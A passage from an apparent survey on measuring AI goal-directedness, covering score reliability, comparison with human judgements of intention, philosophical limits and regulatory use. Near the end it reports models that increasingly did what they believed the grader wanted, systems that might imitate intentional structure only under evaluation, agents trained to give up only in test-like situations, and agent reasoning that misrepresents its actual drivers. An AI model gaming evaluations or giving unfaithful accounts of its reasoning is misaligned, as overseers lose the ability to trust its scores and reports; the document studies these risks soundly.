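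Studies often give a bootstrap interval instead of an ICC. Researchers draw thousands of random samples from their own results, allowing repeats, and average each one. The interval contains the middle 95% of these averages. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, gives an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for three runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a fixed set of tasks, and a second interval that also resamples the tasks. Both intervals describe uncertainty about an average, so neither predicts the score of a new complete run.

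Measures of goal-directedness have so far had weaker checks. Xu and Rivera independently trained 30 classifiers for each combination of clues in their small MDPs, and drew error bars two standard deviations wide. They also repeated their language-model experiment with a second seed and saw negligible variation. This shows that the classifiers' accuracy was stable, but two equally accurate classifiers can still disagree about a particular policy. To measure this disagreement, an evaluator could have all 30 rate the same policies and calculate the ICC of the ratings.

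MacDermott and colleagues averaged unknown-goal MEG over several runs of the search for a utility function. Those runs differ because of the search, not the agent. If the evaluator can calculate each score exactly, every run gives a lower bound on the same maximum, so the highest score is a better estimate than the average. Language models ranked similarly across the four block-building tasks from Everitt and colleagues, which is closer to a retest with new tasks, though the tasks differed in difficulty and required different abilities. None of these results is a retest coefficient for an agent's goal-directedness.

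### Retraining from another seed

Results in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks from rewards, can vary with the random seed. In 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that ten training runs of one algorithm, identical except for the seed, could be split into two groups of five whose average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest.

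The interquartile mean suits comparing typical performance, but it drops the worst quarter of scores, so it can hide the rare failures a safety evaluator is looking for, such as a mouse that runs to the corner in one seed out of ten. Evaluators of goals should therefore show the result for every seed. When retraining is too expensive, as it usually is for large language models, their conclusions apply only to the one trained model, not to the method that produced it.

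### Psychometric standards for AI

Researchers in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, have dealt with these problems for a century. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, want to apply the field's standards to AI agents without assuming that the agents have minds. They propose a profile of each agent's tendencies, such as how easily users can sway it and how stable it remains when the context changes. Each profile would cover one version of the agent in one field of use, and evaluators would keep testing for drift after release.

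They also argue for newly generated scenarios, because a model may have learned a fixed test from its training data. New scenarios make reliability harder to establish, because if an agent's score changes between two sets, the agent may have changed or the second set may have been harder. An evaluator can check which is more likely by testing a frozen older version of the agent on both sets. If its score changes by the same amount, the scenarios are the likely cause.

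### What to report

At a minimum, an evaluator who publishes a score for goal-directedness should report:

- the exact version of the agent, its settings, the candidate goal, and the floor and ceiling of the scale
- whether the repeats used the same tasks, new tasks or new training seeds, and how many there were of each
- the result of every run, including runs that failed or stopped early
- the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same agent, in the units of the score
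- the ICC with its interval, the number of agents, and the variance between them
- whether the ICC is for one run or an average, and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement
- whether a hierarchical model pooled the agents, with the separate estimates alongside.

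## Comparing scores with human judgements of intention

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. One possible check is to show people the same behaviour, ask them what the agent is trying to do, and compare their answers with the score.

People judge intention easily, perhaps too easily. The shapes in Heider and Simmel's 1944 film had no goals of their own, but most adults who watch such films tell a story about what the shapes want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, cite evidence that viewers get this impression even when told not to interpret the shapes that way. As one explanation, Gao, Baker and colleagues (2019) propose in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* that people automatically search a whole scene for movement that looks goal-directed, and that a more selective process infers the intentions.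 Raters can therefore agree closely that an agent has a particular goal when it has none.

### Designing the comparison

To check MEG on mice in mazes, for example, an evaluator needs clips of mice with a wide range of scores, including some mice that follow a fixed reflex or move at random. Raters watch each clip, say what (if anything) the mouse is trying to reach, and rate from 1 to 7 how strongly it seems to be trying. They must be able to answer "nothing", and the instructions shouldn't describe the mice as intelligent.

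The evaluator then checks that the raters agree, averages their ratings for each clip, and correlates the averages with MEG. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation. If MEG has a reliability of 0.8 and the averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.9, we should not expect a correlation above √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85, even if both measure the same thing.

Success is the main confounder. A mouse that keeps getting the cheese looks purposeful to raters and also tends to have a high MEG, so the two could correlate even if raters noticed nothing except success. A partial correlation removes the part that success can explain:

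$$r_{MH\cdot S}=\frac{r_{MH}-r_{MS}\,r_{HS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MS}^2)(1-r_{HS}^2)}}$$

where $M$ is MEG, $H$ is the human rating and $S$ is the success rate. As an illustration, suppose MEG correlates at 0.6 with the ratings and 0.8 with success, and the ratings correlate at 0.7 with success. The partial correlation is only 0.09, so the original 0.6 would be almost no evidence that people and MEG detect the same thing.

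It is better to vary success and goals independently when making the clips. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, did something similar with reinforcement-learning agents in a two-player coin-collecting game. A player loses two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. They trained selfish and cooperative agents, then made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones. In the first of their three studies, 101 people played with all four agents. The cooperative agents seemed warmer, and the agents without random moves seemed more competent. These impressions predicted people's preferences among the agents better than the points people had earned did.

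Each person rated every agent three times, so the study could also check how consistent the raters were. The intraclass correlation (ICC) of these repeated ratings was 0.68 for "warm", 0.57 for "competent" and 0.56 for "intelligent". McKee and colleagues did not ask about goals, but an evaluator could use the same design to vary what a mouse pursues separately from how clumsily it moves.

### Which goal people infer

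In the 2009 study, 16 people watched clips of a small circle moving through a grid that contained a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. Each of the 99 clips paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with an inverse-planning model, which works backwards from a path to the goal that would explain it:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{path})\propto P(\text{path}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

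The model calculates the probability of a path by treating the grid as an MDP in which every step carries a small penalty and the agent usually, but not always, picks the best move, following the same Boltzmann rule that MEG uses. For example, suppose the circle goes round the wall even though a gap in it provides a short cut to B. If a circle heading for A would do this with probability 0.9 and a circle heading for B with probability 0.1, the detour makes A nine times as likely as B, provided they were equally likely before. People also rated B as less likely when the circle went round a wall with a gap than when it went round a solid one.

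One version of the model assumed a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed a stop on the way. The comparison was a rule of thumb that the goal is whatever the circle last moved towards. The version with changing goals fit people's ratings best in this experiment, with a 25% chance of a change after each move. Orseau and colleagues also allow for changes, but their switching prior makes a change less likely as a run goes on.

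The instructions described the circles as members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a goal, so the participants had no reason to doubt that the circles had goals. The results are therefore evidence about how people decide which goal an agent has. The evaluator also needs to know how people decide whether an agent has a goal at all.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studies how people infer beliefs as well as desires. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch and walks past a Korean food truck. He looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

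Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 scenarios like this one. The table shows how closely their average ratings correlated with the predictions of the full model and of three simpler ones.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

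The scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. The 0.91 correlation came mostly from differences between these types. When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the partial correlation was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the model did not predict the finer differences. For beliefs, a formula based only on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model, though the formula's weights were fitted to people's answers.

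A second experiment distinguished the two explanations better. People watched an agent search for its favourite food cart and had to infer the locations of three hidden carts. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula.

The researchers also left out five of the original 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved that way. That is reasonable in a study of how people explain rational behaviour. An evaluator of goal-directedness would need to keep such scenarios, because the score has to distinguish aimless behaviour from goal-directed behaviour.

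### Checking people against the true goal

Most rating studies can't show whether people judge goals correctly. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) could check this because they programmed the goals. They generated films in the style of Heider and Simmel in which two shapes move around walls, push objects, and help or hinder each other. Two hundred people watched films from a set of 100 and picked each shape's goal from a list.

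The raters of each film agreed closely. When the researchers repeatedly split them into two halves, the halves' average answers correlated at 0.92. But the answers matched the programmed goal only 78% of the time, so raters sometimes agreed on the wrong goal, and an evaluator who checked only the correlation would have overestimated their accuracy.

An inverse planner that also simulated the physics of each scene correlated with people's goal judgements at 0.82. The alternatives, which included the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro and a planner without physics, all scored below 0.6. The planner did worse than people when the two shapes were trying to move the same object to different places, identifying the goal in 59% of these cases compared with 76% for people. It often misclassified the resulting tug-of-war as one shape trying to obstruct the other.

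### What kind of mind, and how well it plans

The agent-or-device calculation compares kinds of system rather than goals. The closest human study is *Mental inference* (Burger and Jara-Ettinger, 2020). People recognise different types of mind, such as those of babies, pets and wild animals, and the paper models this as Bayesian inference over several models of how an agent produces its behaviour. Participants who watched short films of moving shapes needed only a few seconds to infer accurately what the agent could represent in its mind.

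This supports the general approach of Orseau and colleagues, because people also seem to compare whole explanations of how a system works. But Burger and Jara-Ettinger studied which mental capacities people attribute to an agent, not whether a reflex would explain its behaviour better than a goal.

People also judge how well an agent plans. In *Outcome or Strategy?* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), viewers watched a mouse search a maze for a treat and rated its intelligence from 1 to 5. Some mice planned their search well, some forgot where they had been, and some were "lucky" because the program had told them roughly where the treat was. In the first experiment, 12 people gave good planners nearly the same rating whether they found the treat quickly (4.7) or after a long search (4.6). A forgetful mouse that moved almost at random got 1.6. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with each type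 of planner's efficiency.

The correlation was only 0.55 among 30 online participants, and Kryven and colleagues found two groups among them. Nineteen people judged the mouse by its strategy. The other 11 judged mostly by the outcome, and rated lucky good planners 1.54 points higher than unlucky ones. Nearly half of the films stopped before the mouse found anything. In these films, the strategy group rated good decisions 0.32 points higher than bad ones, while the outcome group saw no difference.

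Averaging all 30 people would therefore mix two standards. An evaluator can reduce this problem by ending every clip before the outcome, which also stops success from influencing the ratings. *Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) supports this approach. In three experiments, people used both the plan and the outcome, but they still judged the plan when they couldn't see the outcome. The weight each person gave to the plan and the outcome was related to their ability to reflect before answering.

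These ratings are about intelligence rather than goals, so they are most relevant to planning depth.

### Robots and learning agents

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, found that students rated a humanoid robot's behaviour about as intentional as a person's. They showed 90 students eight kitchen scenes, such as "Ellis mops the floor". Ellis was a person for one group and a humanoid robot for the other. The behaviour's average intentionality rating was 4.14 out of 7 for the person and 4.16 for the robot.

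The averages were equal, but ratings for some scenes differed. People considered a conscious goal a more plausible cause when the robot burned a cake than when the person did (2.3 against 1.4), and the same was true of breaking a glass (2.5 against 1.6). Each scene was a still picture with a caption, which also limits what we can conclude. The caption "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" already implies an intention, so the ratings partly measure how people read the word "lies".

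Thellman and colleagues report excellent agreement on the robot, with an ICC of 0.97 for intention and 0.88 for control, but these figures are for the average of 43 raters. By the usual averaging formula, the ICC for a single rater would be about 0.4 for intention and 0.15 for control. A study with three or four raters per clip could not expect agreement this high.

Serena Marchesi and colleagues published a questionnaire in 2019 in which people look at pictures of a robot in everyday scenes and indicate whether a mental or a mechanical description fits better. This is closer to choosing between an agent and a device, though again the raters don't see the robot move.

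In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people and surveyed 34 others as they watched films of real reinforcement-learning agents at different stages of training. The survey participants' estimates of how much each agent had learned closely followed its actual rewards.

Participants' explanations were less accurate. One agent in the survey was a simulated cleaning robot that learned by tabular Q-learning, a model-free method. It did not plan ahead, but one participant described it as "Calculating the right path where the dirt is". Across both tasks, Hilpert and colleagues counted 90 statements that attributed decisions to expected outcomes and 49 that called them random, exploratory or trial and error. If an evaluator used such comments to validate a measure of planning depth, the measure would appear more accurate when it detected planning that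 the agent hadn't done.

Some interviewees also thought that an agent wanted to reach the exit safely, although safety was not part of its reward. They may have been only partly wrong, because falling into a hole in that game ends the run without a reward, so avoiding holes is a means to the rewarded goal. They may have noticed the agent avoiding holes and taken safety to be a goal in itself.

The survey encouraged such answers, because participants read about the robot's objectives beforehand and then answered questions like "What goals do you think the robot has in this video?" Only four statements said that the robot had no goal, compared with 276 about the outcome of the task. The researchers did not measure agreement between the people who sorted the statements into categories, and they left for future work the task of linking people's inferences to the agents' policies.

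### Language models as judges

People can't watch thousands of runs, so some studies use a language model to judge them. *Just Do It!?* used o4-mini to classify whether computer-use agents had blindly pursued a goal. To check its labels, three of the researchers independently labelled 48 runs and took the majority label for each. The model's labels matched the majority labels in 93.75% of runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82, about the same as the agreement among the three researchers.

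The judge flagged every run that people had labelled as blind pursuit, but about one in 11 of the runs it flagged was a false positive. It therefore slightly overestimates how common blind pursuit is, at least for GPT-4.1, which produced all 48 runs.

This is good evidence that the judge applies the researchers' standard, but weaker evidence that the standard is right. The researchers designed the tasks, labelled the runs, and gave the judge a note for each task on what to look for. Comparing the judge with raters who had not helped design the tasks would be a stronger test. The judge also read the agents' written reasoning, which can misrepresent what drives their decisions, as Chen and colleagues found with four-in-a-row. The judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so it can't validate a measure that ranks agents by how goal-directed they are.

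### Comparing people with MEG, GD and the agent-or-device test

Orseau and colleagues proposed a comparison with human judgements as a next step in 2018. Burger and Jara-Ettinger made a similar comparison, but they tested their own model. MacDermott and colleagues evaluated MEG on simulated policies, and Everitt and colleagues evaluated GD on language models. Neither evaluation used human ratings, so the evidence on how well these scores match people's judgements is indirect.

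Some agreement between people and MEG seems likely, because inverse planning predicts people's judgements fairly well and relies on the same Boltzmann rule. But there are at least three places where we should expect people and the scores to disagree:

- The agent-or-device odds were higher for the triangle's roundabout route to the blue balloon than for its straight path to the magenta one. Raters may well find the straight path more purposeful.
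- In CliffWorld, optimal agents got a lower known-goal MEG when the goal region was larger. Raters who saw each agent walk straight to its goal might not rate them any differently.
- GD depends on what the agent could have achieved. Raters can't judge this from one run, so they would have to watch the separate ability tests as well.

Clips chosen from these cases would be much more informative than a random sample, where scores may match human judgements simply because both distinguish a direct route from random wandering.

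### Is human judgement a fair standard?

An evaluator who wants to predict how people will treat a robot should measure their impressions of it. McKee and colleagues found that people's impressions of an agent predicted whether they chose to play another round with it. The case for measuring impressions is weaker if the aim is to find out what the agent will do.

People often can't tell what produced the behaviour they see. Ying and colleagues had people control the shapes in some films and a program control them in others, and viewers rated the two kinds almost equally humanlike (4.06 and 3.98 out of 5). People may also rate an agent as having intentions without literally believing that it has them. Thellman and colleagues give the example that viewers understand Donald Duck's anger at the chipmunks without believing that he exists.

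People may also miss real goals in unfamiliar agents. Most of these studies use visible goals, such as a place to reach or an object to move. An agent that slowly shifts money between accounts, or that pursues something over thousands of steps, could look aimless to someone watching a short clip. Some evidence suggests that similarity to ourselves matters. Thellman and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people's brains responded most to the mouth movements of humans, less to those of monkeys, and least to those of dogs. This does not show that people overlook goals in software, but few of the studies above would have detected it if they did.

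A perfect correlation with human ratings would be a bad sign, because the score would reproduce people's mistakes. If a mouse always reaches the cheese by following walls, raters will probably say that it wants the cheese, but a good measure should give that goal a low score.

One way to settle such disagreements is to test predictions. In another of their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues had people predict an agent's future actions from its earlier ones. An evaluator could show raters the wall-following mouse, remove the cheese, and ask where the mouse will go next. The evaluator could then compare the raters' predictions, and a prediction based on the best-fitting goal, with what the mouse does. If it follows the wall as before, the raters who expected it to search for the cheese were wrong, even if they agreed closely with each other.

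## What the scores can and cannot show about agency

A mouse might plan ten steps ahead, return to the cheese after every setback, and stop running to it once it becomes worthless. To conclude from this behavior that the mouse is an agent, an evaluator also needs a premise about what agency requires. Some critics doubt that goal-directedness scores describe the mouse at all, while others accept the scores but deny that they are enough for agency.

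### Can a score be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that a score can reveal an underlying property of the system. Their case against behavioural measures such as MEG starts from Dennett's account, on which these measures are based. On that account, two different goals can both correctly describe the same behaviour if each predicts well in its own context. Measurement, however, usually presupposes a single right answer. They argue that researchers who adopt Dennett's stance and then say they have measured a goal are therefore assuming that the goal was already inside the system.

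A probe that works on one system's internals may fail on another's, because two systems may pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. To demonstrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and the classifiers did no better than chance.

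They also argue that a goal can depend partly on things outside the agent. Their example is a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A probe of the mouse's activations might detect "yellow" but not "cheese".

The experiment is weak evidence. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, which makes raw weights hard to classify, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers may be at fault. The Sokoban probes read activations instead, and editing those activations changed the agent's route. But each probe was trained and used on the same network. The argument therefore counts against a universal goal detector but not against studying one agent at a time.

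An evaluator can test whether the mouse is searching for cheese or for something yellow by offering it a yellow object that isn't cheese, much as Langosco and colleagues offered their mouse a yellow gem. If the cheese is always yellow and nothing else is, both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and it matters little which one the evaluator chooses.

A more general reply is that a measure can be relative to a stated goal and still be informative. Anyone can check the claim that a mouse scores 0.19 for getting the cheese, with these variables and in this maze, whereas the claim that the mouse is goal-directed can't be checked until someone names the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this, and are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

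They would prefer to simulate agents among other agents and watch for features such as persistence, without first defining goals. They concede that the simulations may go out of date as people use AI agents in new ways. Simulation also doesn't avoid the difficulty of defining goals, because an observer who reports persistence still has to say what the agent persisted in.

### The thermostat and the choice of frame

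Abel and colleagues make a similar argument about agency itself. They take the four conditions they drew from Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that each depends on a choice the observer makes. They call the four choices together a reference frame. A thermostat illustrates all four:

- Boundary: the system could be the sensor and switch alone, or it could include the heater.
- Source of action: if a causal model leaves out the person who set the dial, the thermostat looks like the origin of what it does. If the model includes that person, it may not.
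- Goal: even a broken thermostat that always gives the output for 20° can be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20°. The observer needs some principle for dismissing that goal as meaningless.
- Adaptation: the thermostat's output changes with the temperature, which looks adaptive. But it always responds to the same temperature in the same way, which looks like a fixed rule.

Two observers can therefore agree about how the thermostat works but disagree about whether it is an agent. Abel and colleagues describe the choices as arbitrary, though they haven't yet formally defined a frame or proved their claim.

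Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a property that depends on a frame can still be objective. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, yet two people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. However, nobody has a rule for converting measurements of agency from one frame to another, as physicists do for speed.

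Kagan and colleagues would rather classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their rules through their own activity. They propose that belonging to Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency. This rules out thermostats, as most people would expect.

The classification still depends on the observer's choices. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but a bang-bang controller is also one that switches fully on or off. Wang's frozen network is even harder to classify, because an observer could describe its adaptation during a test as either memory or a change of rule.

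Fixing the frame in advance solves part of the problem, because it lets different laboratories compare results and stops an evaluator from trying frames until one gives the desired answer. Suppose a mouse that moves at random has a 5% chance of passing a test under any one frame. If the evaluator tries 20 frames and the results are independent, the mouse has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least once.

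A frame chosen in advance can still be a bad one. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's criterion of predictive usefulness might become a principle for doing so. Until there is an accepted principle, an evaluator can name several reasonable frames beforehand and report the result under each. The choice between them doesn't matter if the mouse passes under all of them, but if it passes under only one, the evaluator should state which one.

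### What behaviour leaves open

The limits that Bellot and colleagues proved apply even with agreement on the frame. Their results concern an evaluator who has watched an agent in its usual environment and wants to know what it will do in a new one. The results assume that the agent has learned exactly what its actions do in its usual environment and always picks the action it expects to be best.

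In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The figures below follow from their model.

| Patients | Share | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at a certain level | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Blood pressure at the other level | 60% | 33% | 33% |

The AI now has to treat patients who all take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the first level. B always worked for patients who already had that level, but nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure changes. If A would cure all of them and B none, A would work for 80% of all patients and B for 40%. If B would cure all of them and A none, B would work for everyone and A for 20%. The AI's internal model could imply either outcome, so its past choices don't show which treatment it will now prefer.

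An evaluator can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. With these success rates, the evaluator could rule out A if more than two-thirds of patients naturally had the first level of blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the same data can do better. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range. If the evaluator knows that something will change but not how, the evaluator can't use the data to rule out any choice.

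Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour, however much data there is. Suppose an AI counts as intending to be fair if it believes that a person's outcome would be the same had they belonged to another group. Every pattern of behaviour is consistent with that belief, so behaviour alone can never show that the AI intends to be unfair in this sense.

These theorems also assume that the evaluator knows what the agent is trying to maximise, which is what a test of goals is meant to determine. The medical AI might have learned its own notion of health instead of the one its designers measure. If the evaluator can assume nothing about how the two notions are related, they cannot use the AI's past behaviour to rule out anything it might do in the new setting.

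Suppose that when the designers' measure indicates health, the AI's own notion of health agrees at least 90% of the time. This assumption helps a little, because the AI's preference for B over A must then be at least −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the evaluator knew the AI's goal, the lower bound was −0.4. Both bounds are negative, so the AI could still prefer A.

Experiments can reveal more about an agent's goal than observation can. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an evaluator who designs the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is optimal, generalises perfectly and sees everything relevant. They doubt that language models meet these conditions. A goal-directedness score should therefore come with a description of the settings in which the evaluator obtained it, and it is weak evidence about other settings.

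### Do the proxies measure one thing?

Suppose an evaluator accepts all these limits and still wants to treat planning depth, goal persistence and counterfactual sensitivity as signs of a single property. Three invented mice show that the proxies can come apart:

- The restless mouse picks a new food at random every few moves and works out the best route to it, ten steps ahead.
- The reflex mouse always moves right, and does so again whenever someone puts it back.
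- The short-sighted mouse follows the smell of whichever food is currently worth most, but compares only the neighbouring squares.

| Mouse | Planning depth | Goal persistence | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restless | Ten steps | Low | High |
| Reflex | None | High | None |
| Short-sighted | One step | High | High |

An agent can also plan deeply and have low sensitivity. A navigation app with an old map may plan hundreds of turns ahead and still route the driver over a bridge that closed last year.

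Such cases prove only that the proxies are distinct in principle. They might still be correlated in real agents, as height and weight are in people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists goal maintenance, planning, inhibitory control and cognitive flexibility as separate abilities, but groups them under executive functions, the abilities that regulate thought and action. We would need data to tell whether they rise and fall together.

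The evidence so far is limited. In the block-building experiments, Everitt and colleagues found that models with higher GD also tended to take more measurements when estimating a block's height, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The way GD is calculated doesn't guarantee this result, because in tasks that involve measuring, a model that measures carefully in the separate test gets a higher ceiling, which by itself would lower its GD. But the pattern was clear only for the median number of measurements and was much weaker for the mean. Both scores are also closer to effort than to planning or sensitivity, and both come from the same simulated blocks.

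*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) reports a case in which agents had perfect persistence scores with and without a system for retrieving stored text, but planned much better without it. These scores depended on what the agents could recall rather than on whether they kept to a goal, so they are only indirect evidence about goal persistence.

Even planning may not be a single ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave language models from three families 1,040 planning problems of eight types. They then compared statistical models of the results. One assumed a single planning ability, and others assumed up to four. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, in which the chance of solving a problem is

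$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the language model's abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the problem's difficulties, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, the chance of success is only 0.18.

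Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second, structural enumeration, covers whether a goal is reachable at all and what every route to it must pass through. Increasing model size and the length of written reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly affected structural enumeration.

Adding the second ability modestly raised the accuracy of predictions about held-out answers, from 84.7% to 86.1%. The problems also tested what the models can work out when asked, rather than how far ahead they look when they act. Still, if planning splits into two abilities under one test, an evaluator should be slow to assume that planning, persistence and sensitivity form one dimension.

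No study discussed here has measured all three proxies on the same agents and correlated the scores. Reinforcement learning would suit such a study because researchers can train many small agents that differ in known ways. Without that evidence, evaluators have little reason to infer an agent's score on one proxy from its score on another.

### What more agency might require

Philosophers disagree about what else an agent needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort contemporary accounts into three groups. The intentional view, which the standard theory takes, traces actions to beliefs and desires. The non-intentional view allows actions without prior intention, like jumping up to dance when music starts. The hierarchical view holds that fuller agency involves attitudes towards one's own desires, as when someone decides not to let anxiety drive their eating.

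High scores on the proxies are some evidence that a system has states that work like beliefs and desires. On the non-intentional view, a system with low scores can still be an agent, as the dancer was without planning or persisting in anything. None of the three proxies tests whether a system has any attitude to its own goals, so even perfect scores would not show whether it is an agent on the hierarchical view.

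The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Leonard Dung both treat agency as something that comes in kinds or degrees. Butlin argued in 2024 that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment may be able to act for reasons. In the same year, Dung proposed a profile with five parts: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Evidence that an agent searches ahead with a model could change which kind of agency we attribute to it on Butlin's view, while it would raise the agent's rating on one part of Dung's profile and leave others, such as autonomy, unmeasured.

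Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, go further and argue that intention doesn't require planning. They compare model-free agents to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is fast, intuitive thinking, though they warn that psychologists dispute the division of thinking into two systems.

Ashton and Franklin start from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's conditions for intention. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reward gives a model-free agent something like a want. Training makes the actions that earned the reward more likely, which could stand in for the belief and for acting on it. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

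Inferring what an agent wants from its reward is even weaker, as the CoinRun agent that ignored its coin shows. Ashton and Franklin also propose a test of disappointment, which would use the agent's value estimates to identify what it treats as failure. But the CoinRun agent's value estimates suggested that its goal was to reach the end wall, while its actions suggested that its goal was to move right. The test could therefore attribute an intention that the agent's behaviour contradicts.

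After devaluation, a model-free mouse keeps running to cheese that is now worthless, so it doesn't seem to act because of a belief about what it will get. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, whom Ashton and Franklin cite, counts a habit as intentional if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A trained network has no obvious counterpart to that moment except its training. Ashton and Franklin similarly conclude that we may be able to call model-free agents intentional only in conjunction with the environment that trained them. *Discovering Agents* argues differently but reaches a similar position, counting the training process as the agent. An evaluator who has only the finished policy can't settle the question on either account.

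### Scores in rules and in training

Lawmakers can't always wait for philosophers to agree. Some offences depend on intent, such as pricing meant to drive a competitor out of business, and Ashton and Franklin point out that courts can't enforce such laws against algorithms if nobody is willing to identify an algorithm's intent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) suggests holding manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the harm results from negligence or accident. A score used this way is evidence about a product that people are responsible for, and it doesn't have to show that the product has a mind.

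The Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose, is meant for this kind of use. Evaluators rate a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose: whether it keeps to a stable objective
- foresight: whether it anticipates consequences
- volition: whether it starts actions that nobody prompted
- temporal commitment: whether it persists over time and through interruptions
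- coherence: whether its steps fit its ends and its explanations.

The average score falls into one of five levels. Level 0 covers averages below 1, and levels 1 to 4 start at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6 respectively. Higher levels need more oversight, such as human approval of important actions.

Chiappetta and Mahari describe an imaginary system that drafts commercial contracts and scores about 3.0, which puts it in level 3. If one rater scored it one point lower on one dimension, the average would be 2.8 and the system would drop to level 2. They say the thresholds are provisional and that nobody has yet validated the test or established whether raters agree. A regulator who used the test now would be basing duties on differences in score that may be noise.

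A lower level isn't always safer, either. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest limiting planning depth to reduce foresight. This would lower the contract system's score, but a system that anticipates fewer legal risks may write worse contracts. They recognise that low foresight is dangerous when volition and commitment are high, and recommend restricting long-running work in that case, but this combination can't be identified from the average alone.

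Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality instead of giving each a single score, and they profile systems including AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving cars. Efficacy is roughly how much a system can affect its environment. It matters greatly for harm, but none of the three proxies measures it. A self-driving car can kill someone even if it plans much less than AlphaGo, which searches many moves ahead but can only place stones on a board.

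Once a score has legal or commercial consequences, developers have a reason to train for it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers could use goal-directedness as a training target to make models more autonomous, or monitor it because of the risks. They acknowledge that publishing the measure could increase those risks, but judge that the benefit of a clear picture outweighs this, since developers already have plenty of incentives to make models more goal-directed.

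Training on a score can also make it a less reliable measure of behaviour. A developer who wants a low persistence rating could reward an agent for giving up in the standard tests, and the agent might learn to give up only in situations that resemble them. Chiappetta and Mahari worry about the reverse, a system that imitates intentional structure during an evaluation but not in use. Højmark and colleagues' experiments make both possibilities more plausible, because later versions of their model increasingly did what they believed the grader wanted.

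Boddy and Joseph hope to avoid this by measuring agency from a model's activations, which they expect to be harder to fake than its outputs. They propose "agency sliders" for three dimensions: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. A probe would measure the current level of a dimension, and a controller would shift the activations in a chosen direction until the measurement reached the target.

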